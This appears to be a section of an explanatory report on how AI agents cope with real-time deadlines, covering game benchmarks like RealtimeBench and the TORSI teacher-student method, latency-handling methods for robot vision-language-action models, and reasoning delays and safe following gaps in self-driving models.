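### A test in minutes instead of tokens

To check that tokens are a fair substitute for time, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real clock that advanced the game every six minutes. AgileThinker again scored highest in each game.

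| Agent | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The number of tokens also predicted the running time almost perfectly, at 0.047 seconds per token (R² = 0.9986, where 1 is a perfect fit). This supports the token clock for long answers from one company's service. It provides little evidence about games that move several times per second, where the wait for the first token can be longer than the step.

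### Six games in real time

Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench covers those faster games with 180 tasks, 30 for each of six types of game: *Mario*, *Snake*, *Tetris*, a running game called *Temple*, a steering and shooting game called *River*, and *Bird*, in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. The agent receives a text description of the game and a list of permitted actions. The game keeps applying the agent's previous action while it decides on the next one.

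Each task can run on any of four clocks. The paused clock stops the game until the agent answers, the live clock runs at the game's normal speed, and two accelerated clocks run at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. Normal speed is 1.5 moves per second in *Snake* and 20 frames per second in *Bird*. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in *Snake* or 25 pipes in *Bird*.

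The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev chooses from a set of options, gives a score or estimates the probability that a statement is true, but never generates text (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response on average, and Jev about half a second. The table shows their average scores over the six games.

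| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in every game except *River*. On the live clock, it scored 1.51 against Jev's 13.51. In *Snake*, it collected about 36 pieces of food per game when paused, but only about one piece in ten games live. Its typical response there took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times. The accelerated clocks hardly lowered its score further because it was already so low.

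Jev's scores also fell on the live clock in five of the six games. The exception was *Bird*, where the score was 6.9 with the clock paused and 7.1 with it live. In *Bird*, the agent chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which continues while it computes the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this protects the agent from delay, but they did not test that separately.

Speed alone was not enough for a high score. All ten decision models in the comparison answered in less than a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. StartLux 27B scored highest, although it was one of the slower models at 0.82 seconds. GLiClass, a much smaller model, took half as long and scored 4.42.

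Language models marketed as fast also did badly. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed averaged 1.6 seconds per response and scored 5.95. Its typical response in *Mario* took 0.88 seconds, but one in twenty took 13.6 seconds or more. A single delay that long can be enough to lose the game, even when the average response time is low.

### A slow teacher between games

Pan and colleagues' remedy moves the slow reasoning to a time when the game isn't running. Their method, TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement), uses GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher and Jev as its student. The teacher writes instructions between games, and Jev then plays without any help from it. Jev's network doesn't change. Each round has four steps:

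- Jev plays ten practice tasks on the live clock, and the system records what it saw, what it did and how late each action took effect.
- The teacher returns to saved moments from those games and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down.
- Jev tests a draft of the new instructions at live speed, and the teacher revises them.
- Jev plays ten further tasks with the finished instructions, which replace the old ones only if the average score rises.

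A third set of ten tasks per game, which neither model uses for learning, provides the final scores.

The lessons are short rules that apply to many situations. In *Mario*, for example, Jev learned to release the jump button before starting another jump. In *Snake*, it learned to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev can apply such a rule in half a second, even if the teacher took minutes to discover it.

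After two rounds, Jev's average live score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. That was well above 16.62, the best live score of any model without instructions from the teacher, but below the 28.3 that Jev had scored without them when the games were paused. Producing the instructions cost about $24 in fees for the two models.

To find out which steps mattered, Pan and colleagues ran single rounds with parts of the method removed.

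| What the teacher's instructions drew on | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 13.51 |
| Jev's failures only | 13.08 |
| Failures and the teacher's practice | 14.14 |
| Failures and Jev's practice | 13.07 |
| Failures and both kinds of practice | 19.35 |

Studying the failures was not enough on its own, because the recordings don't show what would have happened if Jev had acted differently. The teacher's practice supplies that information, and Jev's practice shows whether the correction still works at live speed. However, the versions got different amounts of practice, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. *Temple* alone accounts for 40% of the full version's improvement.

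Ten tasks are also a small sample for deciding whether to adopt new instructions. In *Temple*, the instructions based only on failures raised the average slightly on those ten tasks, from 3.65 to 4.48, so they replaced the old ones. But in the final test, they lowered the average from 10.86 to 4.17.

The instructions also helped three other models that weren't used to write them. StartLux 4B improved most, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from *Temple*. StartLux 27B rose from 16.62 to 20.43 on average, but its *Tetris* score fell from 33.12 to 24.08, which suggests that instructions that help one model can hurt another. All of these tests used the same six games, so they don't show whether the instructions would help in a new game.

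### What text games leave out

A text description gives an agent the exact position of everything, but a deployed agent usually has to work out positions from images, which takes time and introduces mistakes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 100 small games that they could see only through screenshots. In one, the agent types a code by clicking on keys that keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, passed 9% of the games at normal speed. It passed 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth and 75% when the games paused.

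Slow responses therefore caused most of this model's failures, even though it also had to interpret the images. Extra reasoning was useful only when the game allowed time for it. Raising the reasoning setting from low to very high increased the pass rate from 58% to 75% in the paused games, but only from 8% to 9% in the live games.

Letting the model run code helped more. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 ms, and its live pass rate rose to 31%. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed nine of 20 randomly chosen games.

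Agents that are slower than people can still do better on some real-time tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Pan and colleagues' similarly named benchmark, includes games and live tasks on imitation websites, such as winning an auction. Claude Opus 5, at a high reasoning setting, completed 70% of the tasks when they paused and 14% when they didn't. On the live web tasks, the best agent succeeded 52% of the time and human participants only 7%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. In the games, people did better, by 72% to 32%.

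Failures that would matter in a deployed system also carry little penalty in these simple games. In *Freeway*, being hit by a car only sends the player back to the start. RealtimeBench scores the furthest point an agent reaches, so an agent that crashes at that point gets the same score as one that stops there safely. Both experiments report average scores, but whether an agent can meet a hard deadline depends on its worst case. Neither experiment includes an opponent that benefits from the agent's delay, as trading and the fighting game *Street Fighter* do.

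The remedy also has limits outside games. TORSI's teacher needs to return to the moment before a mistake and try something else. A robot that has dropped a glass can't do that, so its teacher would have to practise in a simulation, and the lessons would be only as good as the simulation's model of how glasses slip.

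## How do robots keep moving while a large model computes?

A robot's motors need new commands more often than most large models can produce them. Many robot arms take 50 commands per second, or one every 20 ms. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands per second.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a computation time of 321 ms for a VLA with 7 billion parameters, even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Better software and hardware have shortened such delays. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured 23 to 32 ms for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on three fast graphics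 processors.

The delay also depends on where the model runs. Ayoub Agouzoul's *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* estimates the delay for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, at 3 ms on a data-centre processor beside the robot, 53 ms on a computer the robot can carry, and 273 ms over a 4G connection to a slow cloud service. In the last case, a 50 Hz robot needs 13 more commands before the answer arrives.

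Designers bridge this gap by having the model output many movements at once, by adding a smaller and faster component, or both.

### From Shakey to layered robots

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, planned before it moved. It kept a map of its rooms and stood still for long periods while it searched for a sequence of actions that would reach its goal. This worked because the blocks and walls around it stayed in place.

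In 1986, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed building robots from layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and higher ones add more purposeful behaviour. The obstacle layer keeps working however slowly the others respond. But robots that only react have trouble with tasks that require many steps in the right order.

The three-layer architectures of the 1990s therefore put a planner back on top. The bottom layer ran a fast control loop from sensors to motors, and the middle layer chose which behaviours to switch on. The planner could take as long as it needed because the robot didn't wait for its output. Many current robots are divided in a similar way, but trained networks replace some or all of the hand-written layers.

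### Stopping to compute or computing on the move

A VLA that outputs an action chunk produces many commands from one computation. π0.5 outputs 50 actions at a time, which cover one second at 50 Hz. The robot usually executes about half of them and then switches to a new chunk, which the model has computed from a newer image.

The simplest arrangement is synchronous. The robot executes its 25 actions, then stops and waits for the next chunk. Stopping wastes time and changes how the robot moves. The model learned from demonstrations by people who didn't pause twice a second, so the pauses put the robot in situations that its training data doesn't cover.

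In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This removes the pauses and can also shorten the robot's reactions. Tang and colleagues calculate the longest time between a change in the scene and the first action that takes it into account. With L for the computation time and D for the time spent executing a chunk:

stopping to compute: D + 2L

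computing without a break while moving: 2L

In both arrangements, reaction time is longest when something changes just after the camera captures an image. The robot has to finish the current computation without that information (L), then process the next image (another L). A robot that stops to compute also executes a whole chunk (D) between the two computations. With D at 500 ms and L at 29.4 ms, the longest reaction time is 558.8 ms for the robot that stops and 58.8 ms for the one that doesn't. These figures exclude delays from the camera, network and motors.

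Asynchronous execution creates a problem when the robot switches from one chunk to the next. Suppose the old chunk takes the robot's arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Each is a good plan, but the arm is already rising by the time the new chunk is ready. Switching at once would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two plans would make the movement smoother but could send the arm into the obstacle.

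### Real-time chunking, step by step

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue the old one, much as photo-repair software fills in a missing area to match the rest of the image. The method needs no retraining, but it works only with models that produce their output by gradually refining random noise, as π0.5 does.

The method first predicts how long the next computation will take, using the longest of the last ten delays. In the reported setup, the delay was about six steps. On a stationary robot, the model took 97 ms, and the network, image processing and other overhead took about 11 ms. On a mobile robot with a weaker computer and a slower connection, the overhead was 42 ms, bringing the total to 139 ms.

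The robot will have carried out six more actions from the old chunk by the time the new one is ready, so the method fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match them. The old chunk also contains later actions, which the robot can still change. The method gives each of these a weight that determines how strongly the new chunk should agree with it.

| Position in the new chunk | Time since the image | Weight of the old action | Effect |
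|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0–120 ms | 1 | Frozen |
| 7–25 | 120–500 ms | 0.88, falling to almost 0 | Close to the old plan at first, then increasingly free |
| 26–50 | 500–1,000 ms | 0 | Entirely new |

The weights in the middle row come from a formula. For the action in position i, counting from zero, and with the numbers in this example:

weight = c × (e^c − 1)/(e − 1), where c = (25 − i)/20

The weight falls quickly, to 0.19 by the sixteenth action, because a plan for a more distant moment is less certain and the new image may give a reason to change it.

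The model then fills in the chunk. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds. In each round, the method:

- estimates what the finished chunk would look like if the model continued as it is;
- compares this estimate with the old actions and multiplies each difference by its weight;
- works backwards through the network to find which changes to the unfinished chunk would reduce those differences, and adds them to the model's own correction.

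Working backwards raises the model's computation time from 76 to 97 ms. The method also has to limit the strength of the added correction, because a very strong correction made the chunks unstable with only five rounds.

Freezing six actions was often not enough by itself. The new chunk matched them only loosely and could still change direction soon afterwards, particularly when the delay was short and few actions were frozen. The gradually falling weights reduced this problem.

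### Two hundred milliseconds of extra delay

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They also added 100 or 200 ms of delay to simulate a larger model or a distant server. The tests took 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as fast with 200 ms of extra delay as with none, even though that delay froze about 16 of the 50 actions in each chunk. The robot that stopped to compute became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks failed completely with either added delay because the arms swung so hard that the robot's protective stop shut them down.

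With real-time chunking, the robot finished tasks sooner than the one that paused, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. This was apparently because it made fewer mistakes and had less to retry. The difference in final scores was large for lighting the candle, the only task that didn't allow a second attempt.

Most of the objects in these tasks stay put until the robot touches them, so an image from 300 ms ago is still a good guide to where the shirt is. The experiment shows that real-time chunking can keep a robot's movements consistent despite a long delay, but it provides much less evidence about whether the robot could catch a moving object.

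### Acting on where things will be

Part of the future is easy to predict because the robot's actions during the computation are already chosen. VLASH, a method by Tang and colleagues, adds the movements from these actions to the robot's current position and gives the model the predicted position. If the arm is at position 10 and its next two actions will move it by 2 and 3, the model plans from position 15.

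Existing VLAs often made little use of the position they received and relied mainly on the image. To correct this, VLASH trains the model on the same image with several future positions, each paired with the actions that followed from it. VLASH adds no computation while the robot is running, but it can't predict the rest of the scene, so the model receives an up-to-date position for the arm and an outdated image of the ball.

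Using π0.5 on a laptop, a robot with VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves from a human player. The same model returned none when it stopped to compute, when it switched to each new chunk as soon as it was ready, or when it used real-time chunking. In a game of hitting targets that light up at random, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking and 3.2 for the robot that stopped. Switching to each chunk immediately takes as long to compute as VLASH, so its failure at ping-pong shows that a fast model isn't enough if it plans from the wrong position. Twenty serves are a small sample, though, and the researchers were testing their own method.

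Another approach simulates delay during training. The model receives the first few actions of a chunk as fixed and learns to produce the rest, so it doesn't need the extra correction that real-time chunking applies in each round. A further method leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that uses the newest image to correct the next action at every step.

Agouzoul compared all of these with the same models and training data. The table shows approximate success rates in simulated tasks with a robot arm. At 50 Hz, a delay of 20 steps would be 400 ms.

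| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switching as soon as the new chunk is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delay | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| Small correction network | 70% | 58% |

The correction network did best at delays of four steps or more. It also led in a set of fast physical games, where it solved more than 90% of tasks with a delay of eight steps, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. But the simulation always gave the network the current image, as if the network's own computation took no time. VLASH had an unfair advantage in the robot-arm tasks too, because it received the arm's true future position instead of an estimate.

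Real-time chunking's steep decline seems to contradict the tests on the two-armed robot. One likely reason is that the simulated robot executed all 50 actions before switching to a new chunk, while the real one switched after about 25. Another is that a smooth transition between chunks doesn't correct actions that are wrong for the current scene. Training with simulated delay has the same weakness, but it added no computing time. On an older graphics processor, a chunk took about 403 ms to compute, the same as with no correction, while real-time chunking added 64.5 ms.

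FASTER, a 2026 method that this comparison didn't include, shortens the delay itself. Models such as π0.5 normally refine all the actions in a chunk at the same pace, so the first action isn't ready until the last one is. FASTER completes the nearest actions in the first round of refinement, so the robot can start on them while the model refines the later ones.

### Robots with two speeds

Some developers divide the work between two networks that run at different rates. A large one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small one turns its output into movements. In early 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure, the chip maker NVIDIA, and Google DeepMind each described such a system.

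| System | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz |
| NVIDIA's GR00T N1 | Vision-language model, 10 Hz | Movement network, 120 Hz |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics | In a data centre, answers in under 160 ms | On the robot, 50 Hz |

The last column gives rates of movement, which don't always show how often the robot takes in new information. Gemini Robotics sends 50 commands per second, but it takes about 250 ms to turn an observation into a chunk of actions. GR00T N1 also outputs actions in chunks, 16 at a time.

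Helix's fast network processes camera images itself, so it can adjust a grip without waiting for the large network. The guidance it receives from the large network is always slightly out of date, so Figure trained it with a time gap between the two networks' inputs that matched the gap on the real robot. In January 2026, Figure added a third network below these two, which runs at about 1,000 Hz and handles balance. The resulting system is roughly similar to the three-layer robot architectures of the 1990s, except that all its layers are learned.

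Black and colleagues point out that this design limits the size of the fast network and requires its own training procedure. A small network may lack the skill for a difficult movement, and guidance that arrives eight times per second can't make up for that during a slip. The large network also usually passes on numbers instead of a sentence, so any reasoning it writes down may not be what drives the movement, which matters for oversight.

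### Language models that drive robots

General-purpose language models can also act as the slow component. Berman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had several of them control simulated robots and a real four-legged one. When the models chose every joint movement, they produced only 0.2 to 0.4 commands per second, at least 200 times too slow for a legged robot, so the researchers paused the simulator while the models computed.

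Even with the pause, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, so speed wasn't the only problem. The models did much better when they didn't have to control each joint. Several wrote short programs that balanced the four-legged robot for almost two seconds. They could also steer it by sending commands such as speed and direction to a ready-made walking controller, which moved the legs.

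Direct control of a robot arm succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts. Success was far more common when a language model supervised a VLA and could reject its proposed movements, but the VLA did better on its own on most tasks. The strongest supervisors helped only with tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone. Slow answers are also less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table than for a legged robot, because the arm can stay still by default.

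Newer models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, then made ten new attempts at each with only the notes and code it had saved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes in.

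The implications of the 61% result for reaction speed depend on whether the simulator paused while the model computed. If it did, the result is for a paused environment, as in Berman and colleagues' direct-control tests. If it kept running, a faster program must have kept the robot upright between the model's decisions. In either case, tasks such as chess and the dishwasher are judged on the final position of objects that don't move while the model computes, so success rates on them can't show whether the robot would get out of a person's way.

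The delays are easier to see on real robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a report by Playground, a start-up that ranks robot models, places GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every specialised system. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, however, the best language model succeeds in only one attempt in ten. Each attempt takes about three minutes, so a completed task takes about 30 minutes, including the failed attempts. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, attributes the long gaps between commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds.

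### What the robot misses during a chunk

A robot that is executing a chunk can't respond to anything that happened after the camera image used to compute it, unless another component intervenes. In Black and colleagues' real-robot tests, the model started a new computation only after the robot had executed at least 25 actions (500 ms) since the start of the last one. If a cup tipped over just after the camera captured an image, the next computation would start about 500 ms later and take about 110 ms. The robot would therefore respond after roughly 610 ms, in which time a hand moving at one metre per second would cover about 61 centimetres.

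By the same reasoning, the robot that stopped to compute would have taken about 680 ms to react, so real-time chunking improved its movements much more than its reactions. Adding 200 ms of delay raises the reaction time with real-time chunking to about 810 ms. The robot still worked just as fast, which suggests that the six tasks rarely required a quick response.

Starting each computation as soon as the last one ends would reduce the 610 ms to about 220 ms. Overlapping several computations, as Riemer and colleagues did on the Game Boy, would bring in new images even more often. But switching chunks more often also gives the model more chances to change which side of an obstacle the robot will pass. Real-time chunking reduces this problem, and in Black and colleagues' simulations it performed better the sooner it switched to a new chunk.

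A faster component can handle some of the remaining problems. The correction network in Agouzoul's comparison could respond to a tipping cup within a step or two, if its training included something similar. A protective stop is quicker and simpler, but it typically responds to the robot's own forces and speeds, so it may stop an arm that has hit someone but won't keep the cup from falling.

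## How much reasoning fits into a driving decision?

A driving model that updates its plan ten times per second can write about ten tokens of reasoning before each update, and only if it is small and runs on a fast processor. The car keeps moving while the model writes, so it travels farther before the next update with each additional token.

Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, writes about 16 tokens of reasoning and then outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for one such decision on a workstation processor from 717 ms to 151 ms. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a car covers 21.5 metres during the slower computation and 4.5 metres during the faster one.

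As with the robots, the delay can double if something changes just after the cameras capture an image. If a pedestrian stepped out at that moment, a car running the slower version would travel up to 43 metres before responding, and one running the faster version up to 9 metres.

### From response time to a safe gap

The car also needs room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which includes a formula for the gap between two cars in the same lane. The gap has to be large enough for the rear car to stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

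safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, from the moment the front car brakes.
- a is the rear car's maximum acceleration.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest the front car can brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, explains that the formula includes acceleration because the rules allow the rear car to do anything during its response time, and the worst case is that it speeds up.

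Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. With a response time of 717 ms, the safe gap is 21.5 + 0.5 + 98.8 − 56.2 = 64.6 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other response times. Li and colleagues measured the last two response times with and without their improvements on the Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to install in a vehicle.

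| Response time (ms) | Distance covered at constant speed (m) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 151 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 717 | 21.5 | 65 |
| 944 | 28 | 75 |
| 3,770 | 113 | 212 |

Cutting the response time from 717 to 151 ms saves 17 metres of travel, and it shortens the safe gap by 24 metres because the rear car also has less time to speed up. A real car would need larger gaps, because these leave out the time its sensors and brakes take. The gaps also depend heavily on the assumed braking rates, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want engineers to settle with regulators. Very cautious assumptions would produce a car that confuses other drivers and holds up traffic.

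The rules don't specify which part of the car has to respond. If a simple program measures the distance to the car in front and can brake within 100 ms, the response time ρ is 100 ms plus the delay of the brakes, even if a language model takes a second to plan the route around a lorry. The language model's delay affects the safe gap only when nothing faster can apply the brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a planner that chooses among manoeuvres a driving instructor might name, such as overtaking the car on the left, rather than among small changes in speed and steering. It never has to examine more than about 10,000 possible paths at a time, however far ahead it looks.

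### Where 717 milliseconds go

Writing the reasoning took 38% of Alpamayo's time. Without it, a decision would still have taken 445 ms, so Li and colleagues looked for repeated or unnecessary work in all four stages.

| Stage | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Main waste removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 87 | 12 | Encoding three old frames again with every new one |
| Processing images and text together | 165 | 47 | Recomputing context from the previous decision |
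| Writing the reasoning | 272 | 45 | Writing predictable text one token at a time |
| Producing the path | 193 | 47 | Recomputing refinement steps that hardly change the path |

The model processes four frames from each camera, only one of which is new each time, so FlashDrive stores and reuses the results for the other three. It speeds up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once. Like π0.5, Alpamayo produces its path by refining random noise, which it does in eight steps. The early steps determine choices such as the lane, and the last ones make the path physically plausible, so FlashDrive reuses earlier results for four steps in the middle. The rest of the speedup comes from quantisation and more efficient software.

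Accuracy hardly changed. On recorded drives, the average distance between the model's path and the car's actual path fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. When the model proposed six paths and only the best one counted, the error rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres.

Li and colleagues also let both versions drive in 100 simulated scenes. The collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, while the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. With 100 scenes, a difference of four collisions could easily be chance. Both versions drove far too badly for a public road. The researchers present the shorter computing time as a way to run more tests, which suggests that the simulated traffic waited for the model. If so, the results show that the shortcuts made the driving little worse, but they don't measure how much a faster response helps.

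### Plans that don't wait for the reasoning

Another approach makes the reasoning optional. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes LAD, a planner built on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LAD outputs a path whenever its input ends with a special planning token, which the system can add immediately or after the model has written some reasoning. During training, the researchers cut the reasoning off at random points, so the model learned to plan from an unfinished sentence. This makes LAD an anytime algorithm, unlike the DeepSeek model that had no move ready when its budget ran out.

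On an RTX A6000, a workstation processor, LAD took 43 ms without reasoning, 102 ms with up to ten tokens of reasoning and 222 ms with up to 40. Ten tokens are enough to fill two blanks in a fixed sentence, one for the type of situation and one for the manoeuvre. These times don't include processing camera images, because LAD receives a ready-made map and a list of nearby objects.

AutoMoT, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), can run its two models at different rates. A model with 4 billion parameters interprets the scene, and one with 1.6 billion chooses the path. On an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, a decision took 117 ms when both models ran every time and 37 ms when the smaller one reused the larger one's most recent results. The 80 ms difference is the time the larger model needs to encode the scene, and producing written reasoning would take even longer.

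Reusing a scene description that was one second old raised the average error of the planned path only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. The smaller model still received current camera and laser data, so it could detect that a car had moved even if the description was out of date. The test used recorded drives, so the model's choices could not affect what happened next, and an average can mask rare cases in which a one-second delay matters.

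### Faster and shorter reasoning

Some driving models write much more than ten tokens. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fills in a form of 300–500 tokens, with fields such as weather, lanes, traffic signs and important objects. Many fields don't depend on one another, so the model fills them in at the same time. A field that summarises the traffic rules has to wait for the signs and traffic lights. At each step, the model writes one token in every field whose prerequisites are complete. The total time therefore depends on the longest chain of dependent fields and hardly at all on the number of tokens.

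This made the reasoning 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre processor. But even the smallest model of the main design, with 0.5 billion parameters, took 4.7 seconds to make a complete decision, down from 11.3. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 140 metres in 4.7 seconds.

Speculative decoding suits driving because much of the reasoning is routine. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) trained a draft model to rely more on the car's recent movements and the words already written, and less on the images. The draft model proposes up to 16 tokens per round, and the large model, which makes full use of the images, adds one token after those it accepts.

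The better of their two draft models added about seven tokens per round, so a typical 17-token explanation would take about three rounds instead of 17 passes. They estimate that this would be about four times faster and produce the same text as the large model alone.

The large model accepted about 80% of the draft's first few tokens, such as "the car is", but only about half of those around the verb, such as "slowing" or "yielding". The method therefore saves the least time on the words that state the decision. It may also be slower when something unexpected happens, because the draft model can't predict the event from the car's past movements. A system designed around the average speed-up could miss its deadline in an emergency.

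*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese car maker XPeng, replaces sentences of reasoning with two to six tokens from a fixed list, each standing for an intention such as slowing down or yielding to a hazard. XPeng allows 83 ms per decision. On an H100, a data-centre processor, six of these tokens took 39 to 66 ms, depending on the length of the input, while eighty tokens of ordinary text took 279 to 307 ms.

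The next table collects these times. The processors differ, and so does the work included, so it can't rank the systems.

| System | Processor | What the time covers | Time (ms) | Metres at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | Images to path, with reasoning | 717 | 21.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000 | Same | 151 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | Same | 944 | 28 |
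| LAD, no reasoning | RTX A6000 | Map and object list to path | 43 | 1.3 |
| LAD, up to 10 tokens | RTX A6000 | Same | 102 | 3.1 |
| AutoMoT, both models | RTX 5090 | Scene encoding and path, no text | 117 | 3.5 |
| AutoMoT, small model only | RTX 5090 | Path, with stored scene encoding | 37 | 1.1 |
| XCoT-VLA, 6 tokens | H100 | Reasoning only | 39–66 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Parallel form-filling, 0.5 billion parameters | A100 | Images to path, with reasoning | 4,723 | 142 |

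Only one row comes from a computer designed for vehicles and robots. On that machine, FlashDrive took more than six times as long as on the workstation processor.

### What the reasoning adds

XPeng's comparison is the most direct test of whether reasoning improves the plan. XPeng gave the same basic model different kinds of reasoning and measured the average distance, over six seconds, between its planned paths and the paths in recorded drives.

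| Reasoning before the plan | Sideways error, general driving (m) | Forward error, general driving (m) | Sideways error, lane changes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| 40–80 tokens of ordinary text | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Short tokens, without linked causes | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.33 |
| 2–6 intention tokens | 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.31 |

Reasoning helped most with lane changes, where the model has to decide what to do as well as how to do it. In general driving, reasoning in ordinary text made the sideways error slightly worse, and the short tokens did better than ordinary text in every comparison. Part of their advantage came from better training labels, which linked each manoeuvre to its cause. On this evidence, a car loses nothing by reasoning in short tokens instead of full sentences.

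Gu and colleagues also found that reasoning improved their models' paths. For the smallest model, the average error over the first three seconds fell from 0.80 metres without reasoning to 0.67 with parallel reasoning. But the plan took 4.7 seconds to compute, so those three seconds had passed before it was ready. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took 8.4 seconds to compute a plan that covered 6.4 seconds. The error scores don't account for this delay. The largest model's predictions of its own manoeuvres also became slightly less accurate with reasoning.

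In LAD's case, the benefit may come mostly from training. On a set of difficult simulated scenes, the planner scored 68.9 points without a language model and 70.8 after the researchers added one and trained it on questions and descriptions about driving. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating text while driving. The same team's planner built from hand-written rules scored 80.5 without any language model. Many of the scenes were apparently hard only because earlier rule-based planners couldn't change lanes. In a second test, with blocked roads and more interaction between vehicles, the rule-based planner scored 72, LAD scored 40, and the two together scored 74.

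Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid. A model can learn from explanations and later drive without writing them. Other systems write explanations only when a scene is uncertain or risky, which saves time on an empty road but makes the car slowest when delay is most dangerous. The researchers also warn that an explanation may sound convincing even if a separate part of the system chose the action.

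### Fast and slow processing in a driverless taxi

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described a two-speed system in December 2025. A fast component combines data from cameras, laser sensors and radar. A slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and to generate the car's path, which a separate layer then checks. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. The fast component detects that the lane is free, and the slower one supplies a reason to avoid it. Waymo also trains small models to imitate larger ones, because the small models can run in the car in real time. Its description gives no response times, so the system's speed can't be compared with that of the research systems above.

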